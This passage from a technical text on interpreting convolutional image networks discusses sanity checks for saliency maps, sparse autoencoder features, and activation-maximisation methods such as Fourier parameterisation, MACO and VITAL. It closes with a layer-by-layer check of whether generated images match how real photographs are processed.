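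Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, worked out why. Consider a small patch of the image, written as a list of numbers *y*, and a layer of *N* filters *w*₁, *w*₂, … with random values. Each filter is connected to the output by a random weight *v*ᵢ. For this patch, guided backpropagation computes approximately

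(1/*N*) · Σ max(*v*ᵢ, 0) · *w*ᵢ, summed over the filters for which *w*ᵢ · *y* > 0

The condition comes from the forward ReLU, which keeps only filters that point roughly the same way as the patch. Their other components are random and cancel out in the average, which leaves a multiple of *y*, the patch itself. The maximum comes from the extra ReLU on the backward pass, which makes all the weights positive. Without it, positive and negative weights cancel too, and the result is noise. With enough filters, an untrained network therefore returns a copy of its input. The number needed is realistic because the filters are small. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, about a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1.

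Their experiments agreed with the theory. In a random network with 256 filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat from a photograph of a cat, while the deconvnet and the plain gradient produced noise. With max pooling added, the deconvnet also produced a cat. They also changed a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that a trained VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps hardly changed.

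Training made some difference. The random VGG-16 returned every fine detail of the image, whereas the trained one dropped patches that its convolutional filters did not respond to. Most of this filtering happened in the early layers. Replacing the trained weights in the final, fully connected layers with random ones had almost no effect on the guided map.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned the idea into two tests. One randomises a trained network's weights, from the last layer to the first, and compares the maps before and after. When they did this to Inception-v3 in 17 stages, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the guided maps stayed the same throughout. The other test trains a network on shuffled labels, so that it can only memorise them. For handwritten digits, the guided maps from such a network did look different, but they still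 marked most of the digit as relevant, and a viewer could easily have accepted them as an explanation. An edge detector, which involves no network, produced similar pictures.

These tests covered class scores rather than hidden units, and they did not include the deconvnet. *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) tested a wider range of methods and found that the maps from the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and several others, including layer-wise relevance propagation, did not depend on the parameters of later layers. The cropping method in SemanticLens builds on layer-wise relevance propagation.

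Some researchers think the tests are too harsh. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) treats the effect of the weights on the map as a causal question and tries to remove confounding factors. Guided and plain backpropagation did equally well on tasks designed for this purpose. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove the copying result under weaker assumptions about the random weights. But they argue that the maps are still informative if read as the input information the network uses rather than as a score for each pixel.

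On either reading, a guided map can suggest where to crop, but its sharpness is no evidence that it describes the unit. An engineer can check directly by covering the suggested region, running the image again and seeing whether the activation falls, then covering an equally large region elsewhere for comparison. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square, and the activation dropped strongly when the square covered the part of the image shown in the projection. Grün and colleagues found that the colour of the square affects the result, so it is worth repeating the check with random pixels.

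The same experiment gives a reason for caution in the next step of an audit. In a photograph of a car, the strongest channel in the fifth layer responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class score was most sensitive to the wheel.

### The repair of AlexNet

Zeiler and Fergus also used their pictures to improve AlexNet, the network that had won the 2012 ImageNet competition by a wide margin. They examined its first two layers. The filters of the first layer work directly on pixels, so they can be printed as small images without a deconvnet. Many responded to very fine or very coarse patterns, and few to anything in between. The projections from the second layer contained aliasing artefacts, false regular patterns that appear when a program samples an image too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus traced these artefacts to the stride of the first layer, whose filters were 11 pixels wide and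 moved four pixels at a time.

They reduced the filters to 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The new pictures had more distinctive features and no visible aliasing. The network also made fewer errors on the ImageNet validation set:

| Network | Correct class not ranked first | Correct class not in the top five |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, as rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Revised network | 38.4% | 16.5% |

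The revised network also had denser connections in its third, fourth and fifth layers, so the new filters may not account for the whole gain. Still, this is an early case in which looking at features led to a design change, and the error rates support the diagnosis independently of the pictures. The sanity checks do little to undermine the diagnosis, because a map that ignores the trained weights can still reflect the architecture, as Adebayo and colleagues note, and the stride is part of the architecture.

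No requirement for AlexNet had mentioned the range of patterns in the first layer, so finding the fault was validation in the strict sense, although the fault was a general weakness rather than a forbidden concept. A ruler unit is harder to spot in one respect, because removing it may well lower the score on a test set that contains the same rulers.

### Channels, directions and sparse autoencoders

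The procedure works best if each unit responds to one concept. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones, like the unit in GoogLeNet that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. Its top examples may fall into visible groups that a person can sort, but averaging them hides the groups. If half the examples are foxes and half are cars, the average describes neither. The top examples may also all be foxes, with cars appearing only among images that activate the unit moderately.

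A *direction*, or weighted mixture of channels, can be a better unit of study. The engineer computes its activation by multiplying each channel by its weight and adding the results, then ranks the images as before. Finding the weights is the difficult part. Schwalbe learned them from labelled images of body parts, which suits a presence requirement because the concept is known in advance. This method cannot find a concept that nobody has labelled, a criticism that Dreyer and colleagues also make of methods that probe only for expected concepts.

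A *sparse autoencoder*, trained on the activations of one layer, finds directions without labels. Its encoder turns the layer's activations *x* into a list of feature values *z*, most of them close to zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list as *x̂*. Training typically minimises

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ · Σ |*z*ⱼ|

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second grows with the feature values, so it favours descriptions that use few features at a time, and λ balances the two terms. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the layer, and the engineer can collect dataset examples for it just as they would for a channel.

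Researchers have used sparse autoencoders mainly on language models, but *SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) applies one to a convolutional network, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned on Imagenette. Imagenette is a subset of ImageNet with ten easily distinguished classes. Most classes had one dominant feature. Weaker features often represented details, such as the surface texture of a golf ball or parts of a golf club.

One feature had both churches and petrol pumps among its top examples. Flovik named it the "tower" feature because the photographs all contained tower-like shapes, but someone else might call it polysemantic. Whether a unit is polysemantic thus depends partly on whether the viewer can think of a word that covers all its examples. When Flovik weakened the feature, the network recognised fewer petrol pumps but almost as many churches, probably because it could still recognise churches by other features,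 such as stained glass. Accuracy for chain saws rose slightly, which top examples alone would not have suggested.

Imagenette is an easy case. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Flovik found more features that several classes shared. He also worked on the layer where ResNet-18 has averaged each channel over the image, so the features had no positions and he needed a separate attribution method to locate them. The features an autoencoder finds depend on its size and on λ, and they omit whatever it fails to reconstruct. A team that relies on an autoencoder has one more trained component to justify in its safety case.

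Some researchers have recently defended single neurons as units of study, but their evidence comes from language models.

It seems sensible to begin an audit with channels, because they are part of the network and need no further training. Labelled directions can then cover required concepts that no single channel represents. An autoencoder is worth training for layers where influential channels still appear to respond to a mix of concepts after someone has examined their mid-range activations.

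### What the dataset does not contain

For all these units, a search can only return images in the dataset. Examples from a collection of street scenes without wheelchair users cannot show whether a leg unit responds to wheelchair users. If a hospital never photographs lesions with a ruler, a unit that would respond strongly to rulers may appear to respond to hairs, because they are the most similar feature in the hospital's images. Rulers may still appear in the images when another hospital uses the network.

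Large datasets reduce the problem but do not remove it. Something that appears in one image in 100,000 has a 61 per cent chance of being absent from a random collection of 50,000 images.

Units for concepts that always occur together are also hard to tell apart. If every cow in the dataset stands on grass, the examples for a cow unit and a grass unit may be identical, and the crops will contain both. Photographs of cows on a beach would separate them, but an engineer can add such images only for combinations that somebody has thought of.

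## Generating an image that excites a unit

If no photograph separates the cow from the grass, a program can generate an image that excites the unit, and the engineer can check whether it shows a cow or grass. Researchers call this activation maximisation. *Feature Visualization* credits the method with separating the cause of a response from things that merely occur alongside it. However, the plain method produces noise, and every remedy that makes the image recognisable may also add something that the unit does not respond to.

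### The basic procedure

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, introduced the method for small networks trained on handwritten digits and patches of natural images. They looked for the image that excites a unit most, among all images of a fixed length:

*x*\* = arg max *a*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = *ρ*

Here *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation for the image *x*, and ‖*x*‖ is the image's length, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. They set *ρ* to the average length of the images in the dataset. Without this limit, a program could often raise the activation indefinitely by making the pixels more extreme.

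Training changes a network's weights and leaves the images alone. Activation maximisation freezes the weights and changes the image. The program starts from random pixels, computes the gradient of the activation by backpropagation and moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

*x* ← *x* + *η* · ∂*a*/∂*x*

The number *η* sets the size of the step. After each step, the program rescales the image to the required length.

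An image with two pixels, *x* and *y*, is small enough to do this by hand. Suppose the unit computes 3*x* + 4*y* and the image must have length 1. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere. From the starting image (1, 0), a step of 0.5 leads to (1 + 1.5, 0 + 2) = (2.5, 2). This has length 3.2, so dividing by 3.2 gives about (0.78, 0.62). Further steps bring smaller gains:

| Step | *x* | *y* | Activation |
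|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 0.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 4.84 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 4.99 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 5.00 |

The best possible image is (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of exactly 5. Erhan and colleagues stopped when the activation no longer rose by much. With a threshold of 0.02, the program would stop after the third step, which adds only 0.012. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey by Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), mentions two other rules, stopping at a chosen activation or after a fixed number of steps.

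The best image is the unit's own weights, 3 and 4, scaled to length 1. The best image for any first-layer unit is likewise its scaled weights, so the method shows only what printing the filter would. In deeper layers the gradient changes with the image, so the program has to recompute it at every step and may end up at a local peak, where every small change lowers the activation even though a better image exists. Erhan and colleagues therefore ran the procedure from nine random starting images per unit and kept the best result. To their surprise, most runs for a unit ended in roughly the same pattern.

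The procedure can maximise any number that the network computes from an image, such as a neuron's activation, the mean activation of a channel, the activation along a direction, or a class score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) applied it to class scores rather than softmax probabilities. The procedure can also raise a class's probability by lowering the scores of other classes, and maximising the probability produced less distinct images.

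Maximising a unit's raw value can produce an image that also excites other units. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image generated for the hartebeest, an antelope, will probably also excite the unit for the similar-looking impala, perhaps even more strongly. To see what is distinctive about a unit, an engineer can instead maximise its softmax share within its layer.

### Why the plain method produces noise

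On a network trained on photographs, the plain procedure usually produces an image that looks like coloured static. Nguyen and colleagues show one that CaffeNet, a version of AlexNet, classifies as a bell pepper, although no person would see a pepper in it. If the program starts from a photograph instead, it can change the network's classification with alterations that are hard to see. In one well-known case, a network classified an altered photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. Researchers call such images adversarial examples.

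Part of the explanation is the number of pixels. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If the gradient has an average magnitude of 0.01, changing every number by only 0.01 in the favourable direction raises the activation by about 15. The procedure also does not make neighbouring pixels change together.

*Feature Visualization* traces another part of the noise to pooling and to filters that move more than one pixel at a time. Take a row of seven pixels and a filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time. It stops at pixels 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, so it covers pixels 3 and 5 twice and the others once. If all the weights are 1 and every output counts equally, the gradient along the row is:

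1  1  2  1  2  1  1

Each step adds this alternating pattern to the image, regardless of what the unit responds to. In two dimensions, the pattern is a checkerboard. *Feature Visualization* notes that nobody fully understands why the noise forms.

The noise has some meaning, since the network does respond to it. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) note in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* that networks can use fine patterns that people do not recognise. But an engineer who wants to know whether a unit responds to legs needs an image that resembles those the network will receive on the road.

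### Penalties on pixels

The oldest remedy is to subtract a penalty *R*, weighted by a number *λ*, from the activation:

*x*\* = arg max [*a*(*x*) − *λ* · *R*(*x*)]

Simonyan and colleagues used the squared length of the image as the penalty. This penalty replaces the fixed length that Erhan and colleagues used and has much the same effect. In the two-pixel example with *λ* = 2.5, the program would maximise 3*x* + 4*y* − 2.5(*x*² + *y*²), and the best image is again (0.6, 0.8).

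This penalty prevents extreme pixel values but not noise. Compare two rows of pixels:

1  1  0  0  0  0  1  1

1  0  1  0  1  0  1  0

Both rows contain four white pixels, so they have the same length and the same penalty. *Total variation*, the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, is 2 for the first row and 7 for the second, so penalising it favours the first. Blurring the image slightly after each step has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several such remedies in a tool that generates images for every layer.

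The penalties also suppress real detail. A sharp edge is penalised as much as noise of the same height, so a unit that responds to the tick marks on a ruler may yield a vague pale band, and a ragged lesion border may come out smooth. Some programs use a bilateral filter, which blurs an image but largely preserves its edges. Repeating the run with several values of *λ* is also worthwhile, since a feature that appears at only one of them may be a product of the penalty.

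### Random shifts and rotations

A program can also shift, rotate or rescale the image at random before computing each gradient, so that it maximises the average activation over many slightly different versions. Noise that depends on how the pixels line up with the filters stops exciting the unit after a shift of one pixel, but a picture of a pepper still excites it.

*Feature Visualization* used 2,560 steps. At each step, the program padded the image by 16 pixels, shifted it by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees, shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding. Flovik used similar transformations for the sparse autoencoder features in his 2025 study, together with both of the penalties described above.

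The transformations favour features that still excite the unit after being transformed. Rotations of 5 degrees are mostly harmless, but with much larger rotations the image could no longer show that a unit responds only to upright objects.

Neither the penalties nor the transformations give the image an overall structure. An image generated for "bell pepper" often contains scattered patches of shiny green skin rather than one whole pepper. Zhu and Cangelosi found similar repetition with MobileNet, a small convolutional network, which produced clusters of ladybirds, and took it as a sign that the network relies on local features. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the network or the method is responsible. When a program changes pixels individually, adding another patch of green skin is often the easiest way to raise the activation, so the repetition does not show that the network has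 failed to learn the whole shape. A better test would compare the network's responses to a photograph of a pepper and to the same photograph cut into shuffled pieces.

### Building the image from waves

Any image is a sum of waves, with broad waves for gradual changes in brightness and narrow ones for fine detail. The Fourier transform computes how strong each wave is (its magnitude) and where its crests lie (its phase). In the Fourier parameterisation of *Feature Visualization*, the program adjusts the waves instead of the pixels, then converts them into an image.

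The benefit comes from scaling. The program multiplies each wave by a factor that falls as its frequency rises, because broad waves are much stronger than narrow ones in photographs. Suppose the factor is 1 for the broadest wave and 1/50 for a narrow one. The factor reduces both the gradient for the narrow wave and the resulting change, so with plain gradient steps the narrow wave grows 50 × 50 = 2,500 times more slowly. *Feature Visualization* used Adam, an optimiser that narrows this gap by adapting the step for each number separately. The program also separates the colours, because the red, green and blue values of a pixel usually rise and fall together.

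This parameterisation only makes the program build broad shapes before fine detail. Unlike a penalty, it does not change which image is best, so noise can still appear if the gradient points towards it for long enough. It produced clearer images in fewer steps, particularly with the random transformations. It can bias the result if the program stops early, because a unit that responds to fine texture may still appear to respond to blurred shapes.

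### Generator networks and diffusion models

For images that look like photographs, a program can use a second network that has learned to draw. Nguyen and colleagues describe a generator trained to reconstruct ImageNet photographs from a code of 4,096 numbers. To visualise a unit, the program freezes both networks and adjusts the code *h* to maximise

*a*(*G*(*h*)) − *λ* · *R*(*h*)

where *G*(*h*) is the image that the generator draws from the code. A 227 × 227 colour image has 154,587 numbers, so the search becomes much smaller. Changing one number in the code also changes many pixels in a coordinated way, which gives the image a coherent structure.

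Nguyen and colleagues also offer a formula that relates this method to the simpler ones. Each step adds three things to the image:

*ε*₁ · ∂log *p*(unit | *x*)/∂*x* + *ε*₂ · ∂log *p*(*x*)/∂*x* + random noise

The first term raises the unit's share of its layer's activity. The second makes the image more probable as a photograph, and the third adds variety. A penalty on total variation amounts to a very crude estimate of *p*(*x*), in which any smooth image is probable. A generator's estimate is far more detailed and includes which objects occur together.

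That detail is a problem for an audit. A generator trained on photographs from a clinic that lays rulers beside suspicious moles may draw a ruler next to a mole even if the unit responds only to the mole. If the training photographs contain no rulers, the generator may be unable to draw one for a unit that responds to rulers. *Feature Visualization* notes that strong priors produce the most realistic images but make it unclear what came from the network under study.

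Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, often guided by a text prompt. *DEXTER* (2025) searches for a prompt that makes the image generator Stable Diffusion produce images that excite the chosen units. This gives the engineer a description as well as a picture, but a prompt can convey only what words can express. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* criticises the loss of information in such prompts, which is worse for units inside the network than for classes. It proposes a diffusion method intended to avoid this loss, and also objects that hand-made penalties introduce biases from outside the network.

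### Fixed magnitudes and free phases

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) found that the Fourier method fails on newer networks. They used it to generate ten images for each ImageNet class from a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and compares them. On average, narrow waves were far stronger in these images than in photographs. They did not find this excess in images from older convolutional networks such as VGG.

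In their own method, MACO, the program computes the average magnitude of each wave over many photographs and keeps it fixed. Only the phases can change:

*x* = *F*⁻¹(*r* · e^(i*φ*))

*F*⁻¹ converts waves into an image, *r* stands for the waves' fixed magnitudes, and *φ* stands for the phases, which the program adjusts. Phases carry most of what people need to recognise an object, because they determine where the waves combine to form edges. Fixing the magnitudes rules out excess fine detail and halves the number of values to adjust. The method needs no penalty and only two transformations: adding random noise and cropping to about a quarter of the image.

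MACO also produces a transparency map by averaging the gradients over the whole run. The map fades out areas where the gradients were small, so that viewers do not mistake leftover background for part of the feature.

Fel and colleagues tested whether other networks assign the images to the intended class. VGG16 did so for 90 per cent of the MACO images generated from ResNetV2, but only 20 per cent of the Fourier images. They also showed 174 people two copies of a photograph with different parts covered, and asked which copy would excite a unit more. People who had seen MACO images of the unit did better than those who had seen Fourier images. The Fourier group did not do significantly better than people who had seen no images.

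When Fel and colleagues removed MACO's transparency map, crops and noise in turn, the images' class score rose from 5.1 to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs. They also warn that an image may have to depart from the magnitudes of natural photographs to reveal a spurious feature. Ruler markings could be such a feature, because evenly spaced lines concentrate their strength in a few waves. MACO fixes each wave's strength at its average over many photographs, so it may draw the lines too faintly. A team examining a skin-lesion network should at least compute the averages from skin photographs rather than from ImageNet, and compare the results with those of the ordinary Fourier method.

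MACO can also visualise several units together. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used an attribution method to find the six neurons that contributed most to a prediction, then generated an image that excites all six. ResNet-50 assigned 92 per cent of these images to the class it had originally predicted. A vision transformer did so for only 11 per cent, but the figure rose to 99 per cent when the images excited features from a sparse autoencoder instead of neurons. For ResNet-50, the autoencoder lowered the figure to 83 per cent, so it may not be worthwhile for a convolutional network.

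### Matching the activations of real images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) matches a generated image's activations to those of real images instead of maximising them. It starts with about 50 reference photographs or crops. To visualise a class, it draws them at random from that class, and to visualise a unit inside the network, it takes the crops that excite the unit most. It then adjusts the generated image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those of the reference images. For example, an image with twenty eyes will not match if real photographs of a dog excite an eye channel in two places.

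The program sorts the activations before comparing them. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 1 and 3 at three positions of the generated image, and 2, 9 and 4 for a reference image. The program pairs the largest value with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and so on, which makes the targets 9, 2 and 4. The mean squared error is (16 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 6, and the program changes the pixels to reduce it. If there are several reference images, the program first sorts the values for each one and averages them rank by rank. Because it matches values by rank and not by position, the eyes in the generated image need not be in the same place as in any reference photograph.

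Matching alone would also copy the background. Crops that excite a beak unit may all contain grass, although grass contributes nothing to the unit's activation. VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by a relevance score, which measures the activation's contribution to the unit, so the grass has little weight. The scores are computed with layer-wise relevance propagation. Sixt and colleagues found that some versions of that method are insensitive to later layers, and this step has the same limitation.

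Görgün and colleagues compared VITAL with MACO, the Fourier method and DeepInversion. DeepInversion, which dates from 2020, maximises a class score while matching the activation means and variances stored during training. ResNet50 itself assigned the intended class to 99.9 per cent of the VITAL images and all of the DeepInversion images, but to only 29 per cent of the MACO images and 21 per cent of the Fourier images. They also measured FID, a distance between the activations of generated and real images, for which lower is better. DeepInversion scored 36, VITAL 59, MACO 361 and the Fourier method 422.

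These two measures favour methods that match activations, so a test with an independent network is more informative. The table gives the percentage of images for which CLIP, a vision-language model, picked the correct class name from 1,000. The columns are the networks the images came from, and the last two are vision transformers.

| Images | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | ConvNeXt | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
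|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier method | 6.7 | 4.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 10.3 |
| MACO | 12.9 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 3.9 | 17.5 |
| DeepInversion | 29.9 | 10.0 | – | – | – |
| VITAL | 66.6 | 58.7 | 63.5 | 68.2 | 56.0 |
| Real photographs | 69.1 | 70.6 | 65.7 | 64.8 | 65.8 |

MACO does much worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues, who used other networks and larger images. Such scores evidently depend a good deal on the settings. In both cases, the testers had invented one of the methods they tested.

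Görgün and colleagues measured how strongly generated images excited 90 units inside ResNet50, and compared the results with the 50 photographs that excite each unit most. VITAL images excited the unit more than the photograph did in about 56 per cent of comparisons, Fourier images in 31 per cent and MACO images in 26 per cent. An image from activation maximisation can therefore excite a unit less than a photograph does, so the engineer should record the activation of every finished image.

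In one study, 58 volunteers rated VITAL images as better matches for class names and for a unit's reference crops, and described them more accurately in their own words. The comparison with reference crops gives VITAL an advantage, because it uses such crops to make its images. A second study, with 42 people, repeated the task with the covered photographs. For units inside the network, 95 per cent of answers were right with VITAL, 89 per cent with MACO and 87 per cent with the Fourier method. If each person judged three units, as the percentages suggest, VITAL led MACO by eight answers out of 126.

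VITAL took about 40 seconds for a class image and two to three minutes for a unit inside the network. MACO took 23 to 28 seconds per image and DeepInversion one to three minutes. At these speeds, visualising a layer with 512 channels would take three to four hours with MACO and 17 to 26 hours with VITAL, which is another reason to start with the units that influence the decision most.

VITAL still has trouble with complicated objects such as ambulances, and it can show only what its reference images contain. Görgün and colleagues tested this dependence by adding 20 photographs of other things to each class's reference set. The share of images that CLIP recognised fell from 67 to 47 per cent, but ResNet50 still recognised 99.9 per cent, so the network's own accuracy would not have revealed the contamination. High scores show that an image is recognisable, but they don't establish that everything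 in it matters to the unit. If every reference photograph for a class contains a ruler, a VITAL image of that class may well contain one too.

### Showing several facets of one unit

A unit may respond to things that look different, such as human faces and lions' faces. Researchers call these its facets. Starting from new random pixels rarely reveals them, as the nine runs by Erhan and colleagues suggested.

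One solution is to generate several images at once and reward differences between them. For each image, *Feature Visualization* computes a table of how strongly each pair of channels responds in the same places:

*G*ᵢⱼ = Σ channelᵢ · channelⱼ, summed over all positions

Two images with the same textures in different places have similar tables. The program subtracts the similarity between the tables from the objective, so it has to find different textures or shapes that still excite the unit. For the dog-fur unit in GoogLeNet, the image made without this subtraction showed eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. Only the varied images suggested that the unit responds to fur, because some had no eyes and one had upward curves.

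Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018) used a similar approach to find which changes to an image leave a unit's response intact. This is useful for invariance requirements. If the varied images for a leg unit include bare legs, trousers and skirts, the unit probably tolerates changes of clothing. The reward for difference can also add things unrelated to the unit, such as the stray eyes mentioned in *Feature Visualization*.

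Alternatively, the program can sort real images into groups first. Nguyen and colleagues describe starting the search from the average image of each group. VITAL can sort 1,000 crops that excite a unit and generate a separate image for each group. In ResNet50, this separated burritos from dogs' bodies for one channel, and mattresses from racing cars for another. MACO merged each pair into one confusing image. Grouping gives cleaner results than a reward for difference but finds only facets that occur in the dataset.

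### Reconstructing an image from a layer

Activation maximisation is easy to confuse with network inversion, which also changes pixels while the weights stay frozen. Inversion starts with a particular photograph *x*₀ and looks for another image that produces the same activations in a whole layer:

*x*\* = arg min ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*₀)‖²

Here *f* stands for all the activations in the layer. The survey *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018) explains that activation maximisation shows what kind of input activates one neuron most strongly, while inversion shows what information about an image a layer preserves.

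The two-pixel unit, which computes 3*x* + 4*y*, has the value 3 for the image (1, 0), but also for (0, 0.75) and infinitely many other images. A second unit that computes 4*x* − 3*y* has the value 4 for (1, 0), and only this image gives both values. With enough units, inversion can therefore recover much of the original photograph, though the program can freely fill in whatever the layer has discarded.

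An engineer can invert a late layer for a photograph of a mole with a ruler beside it. If the ruler reappears, the layer still holds information about it. Otherwise, either the layer has discarded that information or the penalties have smoothed the ruler away. Inverting an early layer with the same penalties helps to tell which, since an early layer should still hold information about the ruler.

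### Dumbbells with arms, and noodles in the wok

*Inceptionism*, a Google blog post by Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (June 2015), shows images generated for several classes. The images for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells, but every one had a muscular arm attached. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that visualisation could help correct such mistakes.

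The finding is more convincing because the method was simple. It required only that the images share basic statistics with photographs, such as similar values in neighbouring pixels. This constraint contains no information about arms, so the arms in the dumbbell images must have come from the network. If the method had used a generator trained on the same photographs, the arms could have come from either the generator or the network. The images do not show that the network would miss a dumbbell lying on the floor. Testing this would require photographs of dumbbells without people, and the blog post reports no such test.

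The same post introduced the technique that became known as DeepDream. The program starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever a whole layer already responds to, so a cloud that looks slightly like a bird gradually becomes one. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, 2018), Google's release of the code led to a small art movement, and continued research led to images of individual neurons. DeepDream excites many units at once, and the photograph influences what appears (horizons, for instance, tended to fill with towers), so it is of limited use for checking a requirement.

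In 2019, Shan Carter and colleagues at Google and OpenAI published the activation atlas, an overview of a whole layer. They ran a million photographs through GoogLeNet and recorded the layer's activations at one random position in each. They arranged these lists of activations on a plane so that similar ones lay close together, and divided the plane into a grid. Then they averaged the activations in each cell and generated an image for each average. The resulting map has regions of fur, feathers and buildings, and includes combinations of channels that images of single units would miss.

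Carter and colleagues also made atlases for individual classes, which show the activations that contribute to each. When they compared the classes "frying pan" and "wok", noodles appeared among the features that favoured "wok". They pasted noodles into a corner of a photograph of a frying pan, and the network classified it as a wok. Similarly, when they pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark, probably because the ball's red stitching resembles a shark's teeth and gums.

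Noodles are an example of a spurious feature that nobody would list in advance. The altered photograph tested the hypothesis that the atlas suggested, whereas the dumbbell images had no such test. However, the atlas can hide a rare feature because it averages activations, and a cell that mixes dissimilar activations may produce an image that corresponds to no photograph.

### Choosing a method for a check

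Stronger constraints make the generated image easier to read but add more content that does not come from the unit, so no method is best for every purpose. A team can use a strongly constrained method to form a hypothesis about which feature excites the unit, then a weakly constrained one to check whether that feature still appears. None of these images shows whether the network processes real photographs in the same way.

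| Check | Suitable method | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Find a unit for a required concept | VITAL or MACO, alongside dataset examples | Record the activation of the generated image |
| Find unexpected content in a class, such as arms on dumbbells | Class score with the Fourier method and random transformations | Test the suspicion on altered photographs |
| Separate concepts that always occur together, such as cows and grass | Fourier method or MACO | Avoid generators trained on the same photographs |
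| Look for fine, regular patterns such as ruler markings | Fourier method with many steps | Keep total variation penalties low and do not rely on MACO alone |
| Find several concepts in one unit | Reward for difference, or VITAL on groups of crops | Check each facet against real images |
| See which changes a unit tolerates | Reward for difference | Confirm with pairs of photographs |
| See whether a layer still holds a forbidden concept | Network inversion | Measure separately whether the decision depends on it |
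| Survey a layer for missing requirements | Activation atlas | Search separately for rare features |
| Examine a network without its training images | Fourier method, or MACO with magnitudes from similar images | Expect less readable images from newer networks |

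## Checking that a generated image reflects how real images are processed

A network can process a generated image differently from a photograph, even when the generated image excites a unit more strongly. For example, a network may recognise cats by combining units for fur, ears and paws, and photographs of cats will excite many of the same units. If a generated image raises the cat score through other units, it does not explain how the network recognises real cats, even if it looks like a cat. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) devised a check for this problem in *Don't trust your eyes* and found that a widely used method fails it in most layers.

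### Comparing activations layer by layer

Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on Inception-V1, another name for GoogLeNet. They generated images for the units in the last layer, because each of these stands for one known class, whereas nobody can be sure what a hidden unit ought to respond to. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose some classes and generate several images for each. They took ten random ImageNet classes and made ten images per class with the method from *Feature Visualization*.
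2. Collect photographs of the same classes and discard any that the network misclassifies.
3. Run all the images through the network and record the activations in every layer.
4. In each layer, measure the similarity of the activations for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a generated image and a photograph of its class.
5. Rescale the last of these similarities so that 1 is the average for photographs of the same class and 0 the average for photographs of different classes.

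In symbols, the score for a layer is

(*s*(generated) − *s*(different)) / (*s*(same) − *s*(different))

where each *s* is an average similarity. The measure of similarity is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the activations and ignores their size. It is 1 if two images put the activations in the same order, −1 if they put them in opposite orders, and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. Here is an invented example with five units:

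| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 | Correlation with cat photograph A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat photograph A | 9 | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Cat photograph B | 7 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Aeroplane photograph | 4 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 1 | 0.0 |
| Generated cat image | 30 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 0.2 |

The generated image scores (0.2 − 0) / (0.8 − 0) = 0.25, so its activations are much closer to those of an unrelated photograph than to those of another cat. The generated image also excites every unit far more than the photographs do, but this does not affect the score.

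A full comparison on ImageNet is not practical. The largest layer of Inception-V1 has 802,816 activations, and computing one correlation across them takes about a third of a second. Geirhos and colleagues estimated that comparing every pair of photographs from different classes in all 138 layers and sub-layers would take about 1,800 years, so they used a sample of the pairs from their ten classes. They also left out the few layers in which the two baselines differed by less than 0.01, because dividing by such a small difference would make the score meaningless. A skin-lesion network with a handful of classes would need far fewer comparisons.

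### The result on Inception-V1

The score stayed near 0 through about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, the activations for a photograph of a cat would be about as similar to those for a generated image of a cat as to those for a photograph of a pizza. Two other similarity measures, cosine similarity and Pearson correlation, showed the same pattern.

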